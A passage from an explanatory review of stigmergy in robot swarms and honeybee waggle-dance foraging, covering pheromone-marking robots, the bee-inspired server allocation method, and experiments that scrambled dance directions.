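With overhead projection, a camera follows the robots and a projector draws trails behind them. The experimenter can make the trails fade at any rate and use several kinds of mark. But this requires a central computer that tracks every robot, and ant colonies have no equivalent. Physical trails of alcohol, heat or hot wax don't need the computer, but they create fire hazards or drain batteries.

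*Phormica* uses a floor coated with a pigment that turns from white to magenta under ultraviolet light and fades back in about 50 seconds. Each robot shines ultraviolet lamps at the floor behind it and looks for magenta with a camera. The coated floor costs about €25 a square metre, and the lamps about €36 a robot. The pigment works indoors, but sunlight contains enough ultraviolet to colour it.

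Salman and colleagues tested five small wheeled robots called e-pucks on three tasks, running each task 20 times with marks and 20 times without. In one, the robots had a minute to visit as many of 128 floor cells as they could, and the marks steered them away from cells already visited. In another, they carried imaginary objects from two sources to a nest and used the marks to find their way back to a source. In the third, they served 20 workstations and marked each one they finished, with a penalty for serving it again. The robots scored significantly higher with marks on all three tasks. The marks were the same magenta stain in every task, but the robots were programmed to approach them when foraging and avoid them in the other two tasks.

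### Letting a computer design the behaviour

Robots still need rules for when to leave a mark and how to respond to one. In *Phormica*, the researchers worked out these rules by hand. In *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024) used an optimisation program called Habanero instead.

Habanero builds a robot's controller from seven simple behaviours, such as exploring, stopping, or moving towards pheromone, and six conditions for switching between them. A controller can have up to four behaviours. The program tries many combinations and settings in simulation and keeps the best controller, which the researchers then load onto the robots unchanged.

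The comparison covered four three-minute missions for eight e-pucks on the light-sensitive floor. Ten human designers, from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, had four hours per mission and used the same building blocks. The comparison also included an evolutionary method that tuned a neural network, and a random walk as a baseline. Each design method supplied ten controllers per mission, and each controller ran once in simulation and once on real robots.

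Habanero never did significantly better than the human designers in simulation, but on real robots it beat them in three missions and tied in the fourth. A possible reason comes from the mission in which robots had to gather in one place. The human designers had their robots mark the floor continuously, and the real robots got caught in local build-ups of marks and formed separate clusters. Habanero's robots marked only briefly and kept looking for other robots' marks, so the floor did not fill up with marks.

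In two missions, coloured lights identified a target area for the first 70 to 90 seconds and then went out. Habanero's robots kept renewing the marks at the target and stayed near it. No robot stored the location, so the marks served as the group's memory.

In the tied mission, robots had to stop when a light came on, even those that could not see it. Both Habanero and the human designers produced robots that stopped and marked the floor to alert the others. The evolved networks often scored points without responding to the light, by driving the robots to the walls and halting them there at about the time the light usually came on.

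Salman and colleagues did not run Habanero with marking switched off, so the 2024 results measure the quality of the design method more than the value of pheromone. The on-off comparison in *Phormica* is better evidence of pheromone's value. Salman and colleagues also write that no existing technology lets robots mark whatever environment they enter.

### FormicaBot

A robot meant for collapsed buildings or other places without satellite positioning cannot rely on a coated floor. Sheikder, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore built FormicaBot, described in *Bio-Inspired Swarm Navigation on Resource-Constrained Robots for GPS-Denied Environments*, to carry its own means of marking trails. It shines coloured LEDs at the ground and reads the reflection with infrared sensors. In smoke or glare, it switches to puffs of ethanol, and its tank holds enough for about 2,000.

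Each robot keeps the lasting record in its memory, as a map divided into 10-centimetre squares. The light from its LED leaves no mark on an ordinary floor. Pheromone values on the map fade at 2% a second, so they halve in about 35 seconds. Robots share marks over a radio network, so the system is closer to the messages stored on robots than to an ant trail.

Sheikder and colleagues report that the sensors detected optical marks correctly in 88.7% of 150 tests under steady light. The robots located themselves to within 7.4 centimetres on average, which is just precise enough for the map's squares. Each robot drew about 6.2 watts and could run for six hours.

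The group tests were small. As the number of real robots rose from five to eight, the time they needed to agree on a map rose from 120 to 210 steps. Collisions per robot rose from 0.020 to 0.042 a step, or from about one collision every ten steps to one every three for the whole group.

The foraging results come only from simulation. Output peaked at 12 robots, after which collisions reduced it by more than the extra robots added. Robots mostly detected their own marks. Only 12% of the marks a robot detected came from other robots in simulations with five robots, and only 26% in simulations with 20. Sheikder and colleagues ran no comparison with the marks switched off, so their results show that the hardware works but not that the pheromone improves foraging.

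### Too many marks

Most robot experiments with pheromone have used no more than a few dozen robots. In *Testing the limits of pheromone stigmergy in high-density robot swarms*, Hunt, Jones and Hauert (2019) used up to 324 real robots and 400 simulated ones to find out what happens when a marked area becomes crowded.

The robots were Kilobots, 33 millimetres across, in a 3-by-2-metre arena. A projector put a spot of blue light just behind each robot twice a second, and each spot lasted about 140 seconds. The light acted as a repellent. A robot that detected it turned left or right at random and drove forward for a moment before checking again. In comparison runs, the robots ignored the light and wandered at random.

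Hunt and colleagues measured coverage and exploration over 20 minutes. Coverage was the share of 20-centimetre squares that had contained a robot in the previous ten seconds. Exploration was the share of 10-centimetre squares that any robot had visited. The table gives the levels at which curves fitted to the results flattened out.

| Swarm | Coverage with marks | Coverage, random walk | Exploration with marks | Exploration, random walk |
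|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 real robots | 35.6% | 30.2% | 90.0% | 72.1% |
| 324 real robots | 65.6% | 63.9% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| 64 simulated robots | 36.6% | 33.4% | 77.2% | 64.7% |
| 324 simulated robots | 62.5% | 73.5% | 85.6% | 90.0% |

Marks clearly helped the swarms of 64. With marks, the 324 real robots spread out faster at the start, but the long-run differences were not significant. In simulation, marks improved exploration most at 144 robots, which occupied about 2% of the floor. At 256 robots, which occupied nearly 4% of the floor, and in larger swarms, including those of 324, coverage was worse with marks than without.

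The time that robots spent on marked ground explains much of this. Among 64 real robots, those that avoided the light were on marked ground 56% of the time, against 67% for those that ignored it. Among 324 robots, the figures were 77% and 79%. When most of the floor is marked, a mark is no longer a useful sign that another spot would be better. Large marked areas also trapped robots, which kept turning and meeting more light.

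A robot in the light drove forward about two-thirds of the time, compared with about a third for a randomly wandering robot. This difference could help explain why swarms with marks spread out faster at first, even when the marks gave little information about where to go.

Hunt and colleagues tried several remedies in simulation. Faster fading reduced the harm in dense swarms but did not remove it. They also stopped robots from renewing a mark until it had faded to three-quarters of its full strength, much as black garden ants lay less pheromone on a strong trail. The robots then spread out faster at first but covered less ground in the long run. A smaller arena with half as many robots gave similar results, so the trouble came from density rather than the number of robots.

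### Traces against memory

Simulations from December 2025 seem to give the opposite result. Khushiyant (2025), in *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems*, compared agents that remember what they have found with agents that rely on traces left on a grid. The memories and traces could both record food, danger, other agents and explored ground, and both faded over time.

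With seven agents on a grid of 15 by 15 squares, traces alone did not help agents find food. Agents with only traces collected 61 items each, and agents with neither traces nor memory collected 62. Agents that moved at random collected more, 74. Khushiyant's explanation is that agents without memory followed old food marks to places where no food was left. Agents with only memory collected 104, and agents with both memory and traces collected 110.

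In crowded grids, the ranking changed on one measure, a composite score that combines exploration, food and coordination. Khushiyant reports that traces outperformed memory by 36% to 41% on this score, on grids of 30 by 30 and 50 by 50 squares with at least 0.20 agents per square. The scores listed for the individual runs give a slightly smaller advantage of 34% to 39%. In the same runs, agents with traces collected 13% to 18% less food than agents with memory.

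The composite score is hard to interpret. In the sparse runs, food made up almost all of the score because the formula multiplied food per agent by 15. The dense runs must have used another formula. On the 30-by-30 grid at a density of 0.20, for example, agents with memory collected 25.5 items each, which would give at least 382 points under the stated weights, but their reported score is 36.6. Without the correct weights, we can't tell how much of the advantage came from exploring more ground and how much from the count of coordination events.

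The threshold of 0.20 is also less certain than it looks. Khushiyant's equations predicted a change at 0.23, and the dense runs on large grids started at a density of 0.20. The sparse runs on grids of those sizes had densities of about 0.01, and their published results cover only food, so the composite score could have changed anywhere between 0.01 and 0.20. On the small grid, the scores for traces and memory merely became equal at a density of about 0.25.

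These findings are compatible with those of Hunt and colleagues, who asked a different question. They compared robots that responded to marks with robots that ignored them, and neither kind had a memory. Khushiyant compared traces with memory and included random walkers only in the sparse runs, so a high score for traces does not show that they beat random wandering in a crowd.

The densities are not comparable either, because the number of agents per square depends on the size of the square. Hunt's 324 robots amount to 0.54 per 10-centimetre square or 2.16 per 20-centimetre square. Kilobots also physically block one another, while the energy budget of Khushiyant's agents does not account for collisions.

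The two studies agree more on exploration than their main results suggest. In Khushiyant's sparse runs, agents with traces alone visited 90% of the grid, more than any other group, even though they found the least food. Hunt's 64 robots also explored more with marks than without. Traces seem to help agents spread out, while memory seems to help them return to things worth collecting.

Both sets of results are consistent with traces being most useful at intermediate densities of agents. With too few agents, marks are rare or out of date. As numbers grow, agents meet fresh marks more often, and Khushiyant's scores for traces improved in this range. With still more agents, marks cover nearly everything and no longer distinguish one place from another, as happened in Hunt's largest swarms. Nobody has yet tested a single system across that whole range using the same task and measure.

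Marks can still help in a crowd if they carry information about the crowding. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Aina and Ha (2025) simulated agents that fetched pellets through a narrow tunnel. A shared map held each agent's fading record of where it had been, whether it was carrying a pellet and what it was doing, along with how full the tunnel was. The agents learned by trial and error how to use this information.

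A team of eight agents made 110 successful trips per episode, compared with 35 for the best of six other learning methods. Even with the marks, five agents that all learned at once jammed the tunnel, and the jams cleared only when Aina and Ha trained newcomers one at a time alongside experienced agents. Some agents then learned to stay out of the tunnel while others worked. A team of four made 115 trips, so the marks kept the extra four agents from blocking the tunnel, but the larger team did not bring out more pellets.

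## How waggle dances distribute foragers, and a server allocation method based on them

A honeybee that returns with nectar has sampled one flower patch and usually has no information about the others. Colonies still send more foragers to better patches and move them when the patches change. This works because a forager dances longer for a better source, a bee looking for a food source follows one dance without comparing several, and foragers abandon poor sources sooner than rich ones.

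### How long a bee dances

Much of the evidence comes from Thomas Seeley, a biologist at Cornell University. *Honey bee foragers as sensory units of their colonies* (Seeley, 1994) reports experiments on about 4,000 bees in a hive that let him film every dance. The hive stood in a forest in northern New York State where there were few wild flowers, so the bees readily used his feeders of sugar syrup.

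Bees appear to judge a source by how much energy they gain for each unit they spend. Seeley trained bees to feeders 250 and 550 metres from the hive and worked out which syrup strengths would make both groups dance equally. At those strengths, in the first of two trials, a trip to the far feeder brought in 709 joules after the cost of the trip, against 352 for the near one. The far feeder also gave a faster rate of gain, 1.61 joules a second against 1.43. What matched was the efficiency,

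E = (G − C)/C

where G is the energy in the nectar and C is the energy spent on the trip. It came to 45.2 for the far feeder and 45.1 for the near one. The second trial gave 57.9 and 56.7. Seeley allows that bees may use another measure at other times, such as autumn, when they have little time left to store food for the winter.

The number of waggle runs in a dance rises linearly with E, but the slope varies widely from bee to bee. Seeley fitted a line to each of seven bees. One bee's line was 1.16E − 17.7 and another's was 0.39E − 10.1. At E = 50, these formulas give about 40 and 9 waggle runs. The less excitable bee would need a source with an efficiency of about 129 to dance as long as her nestmate would at 50. In another test, two of the ten bees made 68% of all the waggle runs for a strong syrup. The length of one dance is therefore a poor guide to a source's quality, but the total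 dancing for that source by many bees is a better one.

A dance reflects the current value of a food source, even when the source has not changed. Ten bees that drank the same strong syrup for two hours danced at least as much at the end as at the start.

How good a food patch must be before a bee dances for it depends on how much the colony needs food. A returning forager hands her nectar to a nestmate that stores it. The Golden Goose Award's *The Honey Bee Algorithm* (2016), an account by a US prize for curiosity-driven research, explains that the forager judges the colony's need by how easily she finds this nestmate. If she finds one quickly, the colony is short of nectar, and she dances even for a moderately good patch. If the search is hard, she dances only for better patches. Seeley measured this change over 11 days in July, as the wild raspberry bloom ended. The bees began to dance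 for weaker syrup, while each increase in sugar still added about as many waggle runs as before.

### How a follower picks a dance

A 1992 experiment by Seeley and a colleague found that followers don't look for the longest dance, even though richer sources get longer ones. A colony had two feeders at the same distance, one with richer syrup than the other. If followers compared dances, the richer feeder's share of the recruits should have been larger than its share of the dancing. The two shares matched in all 11 trials, as they should if each follower simply took up a dance she came across.

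On one morning of that work, bees from the richer feeder averaged 3.83 waggle runs per dance and bees from the poorer one 2.19. If equal numbers of bees danced for each feeder, the richer one would get 64% of the waggle runs. It would also get about 64% of the recruits if followers chose among the runs at random.

Dancers help keep the choice random by moving around. A long dance consists of several bouts, and the dancer drifts across the comb during each bout and shifts about three centimetres between bouts. Seeley found that dances for a feeder 350 metres away overlapped widely with dances for a raspberry patch 6.5 kilometres away, so a follower at any spot could meet either.

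The 1992 study suggested that a colony collects more food if its foragers spread out over the advertised sources than if they crowd onto the best one. Bees also differ so much in how long they dance that a follower who compared two dances would often choose the bee that tends to dance longer rather than the one advertising the better source.

Followers behave as if they used the choice function for ants at a fork with k = 0 and n = 1, and with waggle runs in place of pheromone. This proportional response makes it easier for a colony to leave an established source. Suppose 95 bees each make 10 waggle runs for an old patch, and 5 bees each make 40 for a new and better one. The new patch has 200 of the 1,150 runs, so it gets about 17% of the recruits although only 5% of the foragers work there. With n = 2, it would get only about 4% of the recruits, and its share of the foragers would shrink.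 Black garden ants in the feeder experiments had trouble leaving an established source in this way, while honeybee colonies shift quickly when a better source appears.

### Equal value per forager

In 1988, John Vande Vate, an engineer at Georgia Tech, heard Seeley on the radio describing how colonies divide their foragers. He asked two colleagues, John Bartholdi and Craig Tovey, whether engineers could make the bees more efficient. The three engineers and Seeley published a model of how colonies divide foragers in 1993. It predicts that foragers will settle into a pattern in which they all collect value at the same rate, wherever they work.

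A simplified calculation shows why. Let source i have nᵢ foragers, and let each make dᵢ waggle runs an hour on average. A fraction xᵢ of them abandon the source each hour. If R bees an hour take up a dance at random, source i gains recruits in proportion to its share of the dancing. Its numbers stop changing when gains equal losses:

R nᵢdᵢ / Σ nⱼdⱼ = xᵢnᵢ

The nᵢ on each side cancels, which leaves dᵢ/xᵢ = Σ nⱼdⱼ / R. The right-hand side is the same for every source in use, so dᵢ/xᵢ is too. Bees dance more for a better source and abandon it less, so two sources can have the same ratio only if they are equally good for the bees that work there. Crowding makes them equal, because recruits keep joining the better source until each bee's harvest there falls to the level found elsewhere.

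"Value" here means whatever the bees measure. If they measure energy efficiency, sources at different distances will give only roughly equal nectar income per hour. In Seeley's first trial, the two feeders that bees would dance for equally differed by about 12% in energy gained per second.

Seeley and Tovey tested the model for a week in July 1991, using artificial nectar sources and a colony of 4,000 individually labelled bees. Golden Goose Award reports that the bees followed the model well, but gives no figures.

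Dividing foragers so that each collects equal value can produce less than the largest possible total. Suppose a colony divides 100 foragers between a clover field and some lime trees. With *a* bees, the clover yields 10*a* − 0.05*a*² units of nectar an hour, and with *b* bees, the trees yield 6*b* − 0.01*b*². The yield per bee is therefore 10 − 0.05*a* on the clover and 6 − 0.01*b* on the trees. Setting these equal, with *a* + *b* = 100, gives *a* ≈ 83.

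The total is largest when one more bee would add the same amount at either source. The gain from one more bee is 10 − 0.1*a* on the clover and 6 − 0.02*b* on the trees, and these are equal when *a* = 50 and *b* = 50.

| | Equal yield per bee | Largest total |
|---|---|---|
| Bees on clover, bees on trees | 83, 17 | 50, 50 |
| Yield per bee on clover, on trees | 5.83, 5.83 | 7.50, 5.50 |
| Gain from one more bee on clover, on trees | 1.67, 5.67 | 5.00, 5.00 |
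| Total yield | 583 | 650 |

The bees' rule yields about 10% less than the largest possible harvest. At the 83–17 split, moving one bee from the clover to the trees would raise the total by about 4 units. No forager has a reason to make that move, because she collects the same at either place. Most of the gain would go to the bees remaining on the clover, which would each find a little more nectar.

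At the 50–50 split, a clover forager brings home 7.5 units and a tree forager 5.5. The clover bees dance longer and attract recruits, so the colony drifts away from the best split.

The loss depends on how the yield per bee falls as more bees arrive. If the trees yielded 10*b* − 0.01*b*², so that the first few bees did equally well at either source, both calculations would put about 17 bees on the clover and 83 on the trees, and the bees' rule would also give the largest total.

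A rule that always found the largest total would need information that a forager lacks. She can measure what she brings home, but not how much her presence reduces what the other bees collect.

### Servers as foragers

Tovey spent more than a decade looking for an engineering use for the model, and tried it on highway traffic without success. Then Sunil Nakrani, a graduate student at Oxford, asked him about a web hosting problem. A hosting company runs websites for many clients on a limited number of servers, and demand for each site can rise or fall without warning. For security reasons, a server can run only one client's application at a time, so the company has to decide how many servers each client gets.

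In 2004, Nakrani and Tovey published a server allocation method based on the bee model in *On honey bees and dynamic server allocation in internet hosting centers*. According to *Social Algorithms* (2018), the method was probably the first algorithm inspired by bees. Servers correspond to foragers, each client's request queue to a flower patch, and the client's payments to nectar.

*The Waggle Dance of Internet Servers* (Szpiro, 2006) describes a method in which a server that has handled requests from a queue posts a note about that queue on a shared notice board, with a set probability. Other servers are more likely to read the board if their own queue is less profitable. A server that reads a note compares it with its own recent experience to decide whether to switch queues.

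Notes about better queues stay on the board longer. Georgia Tech's *Bee Strategy Helps Servers Run More Sweetly* (2007) says how long a note stays up depends on demand for the site and on how much revenue its users may bring in. Suppose servers post one note a minute for a shop and one a minute for a bank. If shop notes last six minutes and bank notes last two, the board will hold about six notes for the shop and two for the bank. A server that reads a note at random will choose the shop three times in four, just as a bee is more likely to come across a dance for a source when other bees dance for it more.

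Unlike a dancing bee, a server can post a note and resume serving requests, and another server can read the note minutes later. The notes are therefore closer to stigmergy than to a dance, except that they expire at a set time instead of evaporating like pheromone.

Switching takes time in both systems. A recruited bee may need several trips to find a new patch. A server has to wipe the old application and load the new one, which Szpiro says takes about five minutes, during which it earns nothing.

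Suppose a server earns $1 a minute, could earn $1.50 a minute on another queue during a surge, and earns nothing for the five minutes it takes to switch. After T minutes, it will have earned T dollars if it stays and 1.5(T − 5) if it switches. These are equal at T = 15, so the surge must last more than 15 minutes for the switch to pay. If the server then has to switch back and lose another five minutes, the surge must last more than 25 minutes.

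Servers would waste a lot of time if they switched queues for every short surge in demand. The bee method limits this because only some servers read the board at any moment, and those on profitable queues rarely do. The method's randomness also makes it less likely that every idle server will switch to the same queue.

### How the server method performed

Nakrani and Tovey compared their method with three others, using simulated requests and records of real commercial traffic. The greedy method divides time into periods and gives each client the number of servers that would have been most profitable in the previous period. The best fixed allocation never moves a server, but choosing it requires knowing all the traffic in advance. The all-knowing method also requires this knowledge, but it can change the allocation as demand changes. No company could run it, but it gives a standard for judging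 the others.

The bee method earned more than the greedy method and the best fixed allocation when demand was highly variable, but the greedy method could earn more when demand varied little.

The yield example helps explain the result for steady demand. If the yields of the clover and the trees stay constant from hour to hour, the greedy method can work out the 50–50 split from the previous hour and collect 650 units, while the bees' rule still collects 583. When demand changes quickly, the previous period is a poor guide. If two websites took turns being busy, one period each, the greedy method would keep sending servers to the site that had just gone quiet.

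Equalising revenue per server could also waste machines. Suppose a company has 30 servers, each able to handle 100 requests an hour. An auction site receives 1,000 requests an hour worth 2 cents each, and a news site has a practically endless queue of requests worth 1 cent each. Ten servers are enough for the auction site, but equalising revenue would put 20 there, because each would then earn $1 an hour, the same as a server on the news site. The company would make $30 an hour with this split, and $40 with 10 servers on the auction site and 20 on the news site.

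Nakrani and Tovey's abstract contains no percentages, and other accounts give different ones:

- Szpiro writes that the bee method was 1% to 50% more profitable than two of the three other methods, and does not mention that the greedy method could win.
- Georgia Tech's *Honeybees and the Internet* (2004), which reproduces an article from *The Economist*, gives an advantage of up to 20% over the greedy method when traffic was highly variable.
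- Georgia Tech's 2007 press release says the method typically improved service by 4% to 25% in tests based on real traffic.

The figures may all be correct, because they come from different comparisons. The 50% could come from a test against the best fixed allocation, which should do badly when demand swings widely. The 2007 range is for improvement over the way companies commonly ran their servers, but accounts of that practice differ. The 2004 article says most hosting companies based their allocation on the greedy method, while the 2007 release describes servers that stay with one website. None of these figures is a general estimate of how much a company would gain.

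The sources also contradict each other about the all-knowing method. Szpiro says it earned more than the bee method, while Golden Goose Award says the bee method earned more under highly variable conditions. No method can earn more than one that knows every future request and chooses the most profitable schedule. Golden Goose Award most likely confused the all-knowing method with the best fixed allocation, which also relies on knowledge of the future and which the bee method did beat.

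Golden Goose Award also says that major web hosting companies now use the algorithm, but it names none of them. The tests are evidence that the method can work on realistic traffic, but they don't show whether it saved any particular company money.

In a 2018 talk that Georgia Tech reported, Tovey said that nature-inspired methods are usually much weaker than classical ones when a problem is static and well defined and the data are predictable. For the travelling salesman problem, nature-inspired methods find good but not optimal tours of about 100 cities, while the best classical programs find optimal tours of 20,000 or more. He expects imitating insects to help when demand keeps changing and information is incomplete, and the server results fit that view.

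Researchers are still adapting honeybee methods to cloud computing. *Modified Honey Bee Algorithm with Random Selection of Virtual Machines* (Sharmah and Bora, 2025) presents a version that spreads work over virtual machines, which are software computers that share physical hardware.

The name "bee algorithm" also covers methods that do not allocate workers to changing demand. Karaboga introduced one of these, the artificial bee colony method, in 2005. In it, each food source is a possible solution to a mathematical problem. *Social Algorithms* describes one forager working on each source and sharing what it finds with onlookers, which choose a source at random with probabilities that depend on quality. Scouts search at random for new solutions, and a forager whose source is poor may have to become a scout. The onlookers' random choice resembles dance following, but the goal is to find one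 good solution, so there is no reason to keep bees on several sources once the search is over.

### Copying the movement

Other engineers have copied the dance's movements instead of the way it divides foragers. *Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers* (2018) describes the most literal copy, a robot bee. Live bees followed its dances, and it recruited foragers.

Small drones can also signal by moving. *Waggle-Dance-Inspired Multi-UAV Recruitment with RGB and Synthetic Event Vision* (Zhang, 2026) simulates one drone that advertises work at two sites to up to three others, which watch it through cameras. The signalling drone flies up and down to start a message, traces six binary digits (a V for 0 and an upside-down V for 1), then flies left and right to end it. It hovers after each movement so the watchers can tell where one ends and the next begins.

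The first two digits identified the site, the next two its quality and the last two how many drones it could use. For example, 01 10 10 meant site A, quality 2, room for two drones. The watchers already had a map with both sites on it, so the message did not need to include a direction or distance. Unlike a waggle dance, it included the number of workers the site needed.

In the main test, site A had two units of work and site B had four, and A was advertised as the better site. Two drones went to A and one to B. When no work remained at A, the signalling drone withdrew the offer for it, and all three drones went to B. They finished all six units in about 494 seconds with ordinary cameras. With simulated event cameras, which register only changes in brightness, they took 517 seconds, mostly because the signalling drone made extra movements to help the watchers find it.

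Each six-digit message took about 95 seconds. A radio could send the same digits in a tiny fraction of a second, so signalling by movement makes sense only where radio is unavailable or undesirable.

Zhang's drones also chose their work differently from bees. A bee follows one dance and doesn't plan where her nestmates should go. Each drone waited for the offers from both sites, ranked them by quality and worked out where every drone should go, filling the better site first. It then carried out its own part of the plan.

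The shared plan worked as long as every drone received the same messages. When Zhang blacked out one drone's camera, that drone stayed where it was. The other two still left one of the places at site A for it, so a unit of work remained there after the first round. They finished four units in total instead of six.

Zhang ran each case once for each type of camera, with fixed settings and no random variation. A safety program let only one drone move at a time, and the simulator itself triggered the advertisements for new work. The tests therefore show that the signalling can work in simulation, but not how often it would fail outdoors or whether it would divide a larger group of drones well.

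## Whether dance directions increase what a colony collects

The server method and Zhang's drones both assume that agents do better when others share the location of work. Biologists can test this assumption in honeybees by scrambling the directions in the dances and measuring what the colony brings home. Directions raised the harvest in some places and seasons and made no measurable difference in others. In one experiment, colonies did better without them.

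### How to scramble a dance

A bee on a vertical comb sets the angle of her waggle run relative to gravity. If an experimenter lays the comb flat and keeps it dark, she still dances, but her runs point in random directions. A view of the sun, blue sky or a lamp gives her a new reference, and the runs usually line up again. An experimenter can therefore restore or remove the directional information in the dances by uncovering or covering a window, without moving the combs.

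Dancers in a dark, flat hive still excite their nestmates and hand out samples of nectar. Other bees learn that food exists and what it smells like, but not which way to fly. The experiment therefore measures the value of the directions, not of dancing as a whole.

Scrambling the directions could also change how much bees dance. UC San Diego's *Bee dancing is better with the right audience* describes a 2026 study in which the bees around a dancer influenced her dance, so she might behave differently if her followers lose interest. But *Dance Communication Affects Consistency, but Not Breadth, of Resource Use* (Donaldson-Matasci and Dornhaus, 2014) cites earlier work that found bees danced equally often with and without directions.

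### Nectar and pollen with and without directions

In *Honeybee colonies achieve fitness through dancing*, Sherman and Visscher (2002) compared two colonies in California. Dances with scrambled directions recruited fewer bees to syrup feeders than normal dances did. When the colonies foraged on flowers, directions increased the food they collected in winter but had no clear effect in summer or autumn.

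Anna Dornhaus set up two hives of about 5,000 bees at each of three sites, in Spain, Germany and India, and weighed them daily because a hive's weight mostly reflects its nectar (*The role of communication in the foraging process of social bees*, 2002). In the Indian forest, the median change was a gain of 5 grams on days when dances gave directions and a loss of 65 grams on days when they didn't. The medians were 0 and −40 grams in Germany and −60 and −75 grams in Spain, and neither difference was statistically significant. She and Lars Chittka published the results in 2004 as evidence that directions help in tropical habitats but may not in temperate ones.

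The European results are weak evidence that directions have no value there. The daily changes ranged from a loss of 630 grams to a gain of 710, so a test with only two hives per site could easily have missed a modest benefit. However, Dornhaus also followed two smaller German hives from May to September and again found no effect.

In India, dance directions did not significantly change how many bees left the hive. The median count in an hour of observation each day was 759 departures with directions and 699 without. Colonies with directions gained more weight on busier days, but extra flights did not reliably bring in more food when directions were missing. Dornhaus's explanation is that few trees in a tropical forest bloom at once, but each may have millions of flowers, so a bee that searches alone may find a great deal of food or almost none.

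She supported this with maps of the places that bees danced for. In India, the average distance between a site and its nearest neighbour was 0.53 times what it would be if the sites were scattered randomly. In temperate habitats, this ratio was closer to 1. But several bees dancing for one tree also count as a cluster, so the maps may partly reflect recruitment.

In *How habitat affects the benefits of communication in collectively foraging honey bees* (2012), Donaldson-Matasci and Dornhaus report five experiments in the desert and grassland around Tucson, Arizona, each with six colonies of about 10,000 bees. Dance directions improved foraging in only one of the five habitats. The directions helped most where many plant species were in flower and each patch held many flowers.

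Colonies gathered about as many types of pollen a day with dance directions as without, but those without directions were more likely to bring in rare types that appeared in no other sample. Where patches held many flowers, colonies that collected more of these rare types tended to collect less pollen overall. Directions thus seem to make foragers explore less and keep to patches that have already proved good.

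A larger German experiment found a clear effect on pollen but none on nectar. Nürnberger, Steffan-Dewenter and Härtel (2017) rotated 24 colonies among eight farming landscapes in late summer for *Combined effects of waggle dance communication and landscape heterogeneity*. Flowers were scarce, and colonies lost about the same amount of weight on average with and without directions. Colonies with scrambled dances collected 40% less pollen. The researchers had expected directions to matter more where flower patches were small and scattered, but the landscape made no difference.

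The pollen result is less certain than its size suggests. The researchers had planned a third group with flat combs and a window, but the light did not restore the directions in the dances. They could therefore compare flat combs without directions only with vertical combs with directions, so the position of the combs could itself have affected pollen collection. The amount of brood, which drives the demand for pollen, showed no sign of such an effect. The pollen traps also ran only on the first day in each landscape. In the paper's *Review History*, a referee wrote that the frequent moves and turns might also have weakened the colonies in ways the measurements did not detect.

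In 2019, Robbie I'Anson Price, Christoph Grüter and colleagues reported that colonies did better when their dances gave no directions. According to Mainz University's *Honeybees' waggle dance no longer useful in some cultivated landscapes* (2019), bees in these colonies made foraging trips eight minutes longer, and the colonies produced 29% more honey over 18 days. Grüter attributes this mainly to time saved, because bees lose interest in a meaningless dance and leave the hive sooner to search for themselves.

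### Whether short experiments hide the benefit

Five years earlier, Grüter had co-written the main defence of the dance, *Dancing Bees Improve Colony Foraging Success as Long-Term Benefits Outweigh Short-Term Costs* (Schürch and Grüter, 2014). Schürch and Grüter argue that experimenters had switched colonies between normal and scrambled dances too quickly. A bee that learns of a good patch on the last day with directions may return to it the next day, when the dances are scrambled, and her harvest then counts in favour of scrambled dances.

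Suppose that a day of oriented dancing reduces a colony's nectar collection by 6 grams that day, because recruits wait for dances and then have trouble finding the flowers, but adds 2 grams on each of the next ten days. A colony that always has directions will eventually collect 14 grams a day more than one that never has them. If an experimenter switches the directions on or off every two days, the colony loses the 6 grams only on days with directions but gets extra nectar every day. It averages 3 grams more than a colony that never has directions on days with them and 11 grams more on days without, so directions appear to do harm.

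Schürch and Grüter tested the argument with a simulated colony of 30 scouts and 270 recruits, foraging for 48 days within 10 kilometres of the hive. A dance with directions had a one-in-four chance of teaching a follower the site's location, and the recruit incurred an energy penalty for finding it. A scrambled dance sent one bee out to search at random.

When Schürch and Grüter simulated colonies that either always or never had dance directions, directions increased the harvest by 21.6% where about one square in a hundred held food, but by only 2.5% where about one in ten did. When they switched a colony between the two conditions every two or three days, the measured benefit shrank to about 5% in the sparse landscape and disappeared in the others. Switching every twelve days gave a result much closer to the benefit without switching.

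The benefit also depended on how long flowers lasted. At the middle density of food, directions reduced the harvest by 15.8% when patches lasted one day and increased it by 11% when they lasted 28 days. Finding a patch took recruits effort the first time, but they could then return to it easily from memory.

The field experiments differ a good deal in how long each treatment lasted.

| Experiment | Length of each treatment | Effect of directions on nectar or colony weight |
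|---|---|---|
| Dornhaus | 2 days | Benefit in India, none detected in Germany or Spain |
| Donaldson-Matasci and Dornhaus | 3 days | Benefit in one of five habitats |
| Nürnberger and colleagues | 4 days, each in a new landscape | None detected |
| Sherman and Visscher | About 12 days on average | Benefit in winter only |
| I'Anson Price and colleagues, 2019 | 18 days | Colonies did better without directions |

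Carry-over could explain why the two- and three-day experiments found so little benefit. It also makes the Indian result more impressive, because the benefit appeared despite a design that tended to hide it. Sherman and Visscher's longer periods should have reduced carry-over, but a gain of a few percent would have been hard to detect with two colonies.

Nürnberger and colleagues dealt with carry-over by moving the colonies at least 10 kilometres each time, so that bees could not return to old patches. This also meant no patch was useful to a colony for more than four days. In Schürch and Grüter's simulation, dance directions reduced what a colony collected when patches lasted one day and increased it when they lasted a long time, so a near-zero effect on nectar after four days is unsurprising.

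The 2019 result is harder to explain. The experiment lasted 18 days, roughly as long as a bee forages at the end of her life, so few foragers could still have been using locations learned before it began. With the invented figures above, a colony that started with no recruits would average about 8 grams a day more with directions over an uninterrupted 18 days, but the real colonies did worse with them. Grüter's explanation about saved time doesn't fully resolve the conflict either, because scrambled dances in the 2014 simulation already sent out more bees than oriented ones did. Other possible explanations include flowers that were poorer or shorter-lived than the simulated ones, and dances that took more time or energy to follow. Grüter suggests that sparse flowers on balconies and roadsides may favour bees that leave early, but in the simulation directions helped most when food was sparse.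 Both could be true if the scattered flowers were also too poor to make a recruit's search worthwhile.

### Followers that already know where to go

Many bees follow a dance and then ignore its directions. Schürch and Grüter cite several studies in which experienced foragers did this, and argue that it makes sense for a bee that already knows a good patch, because by returning there she avoids having to find an unfamiliar site. She may still learn from the dance that a particular kind of flower is yielding nectar at that hour. The giant tropical ants that trusted their memory over a misleading trail behaved similarly.

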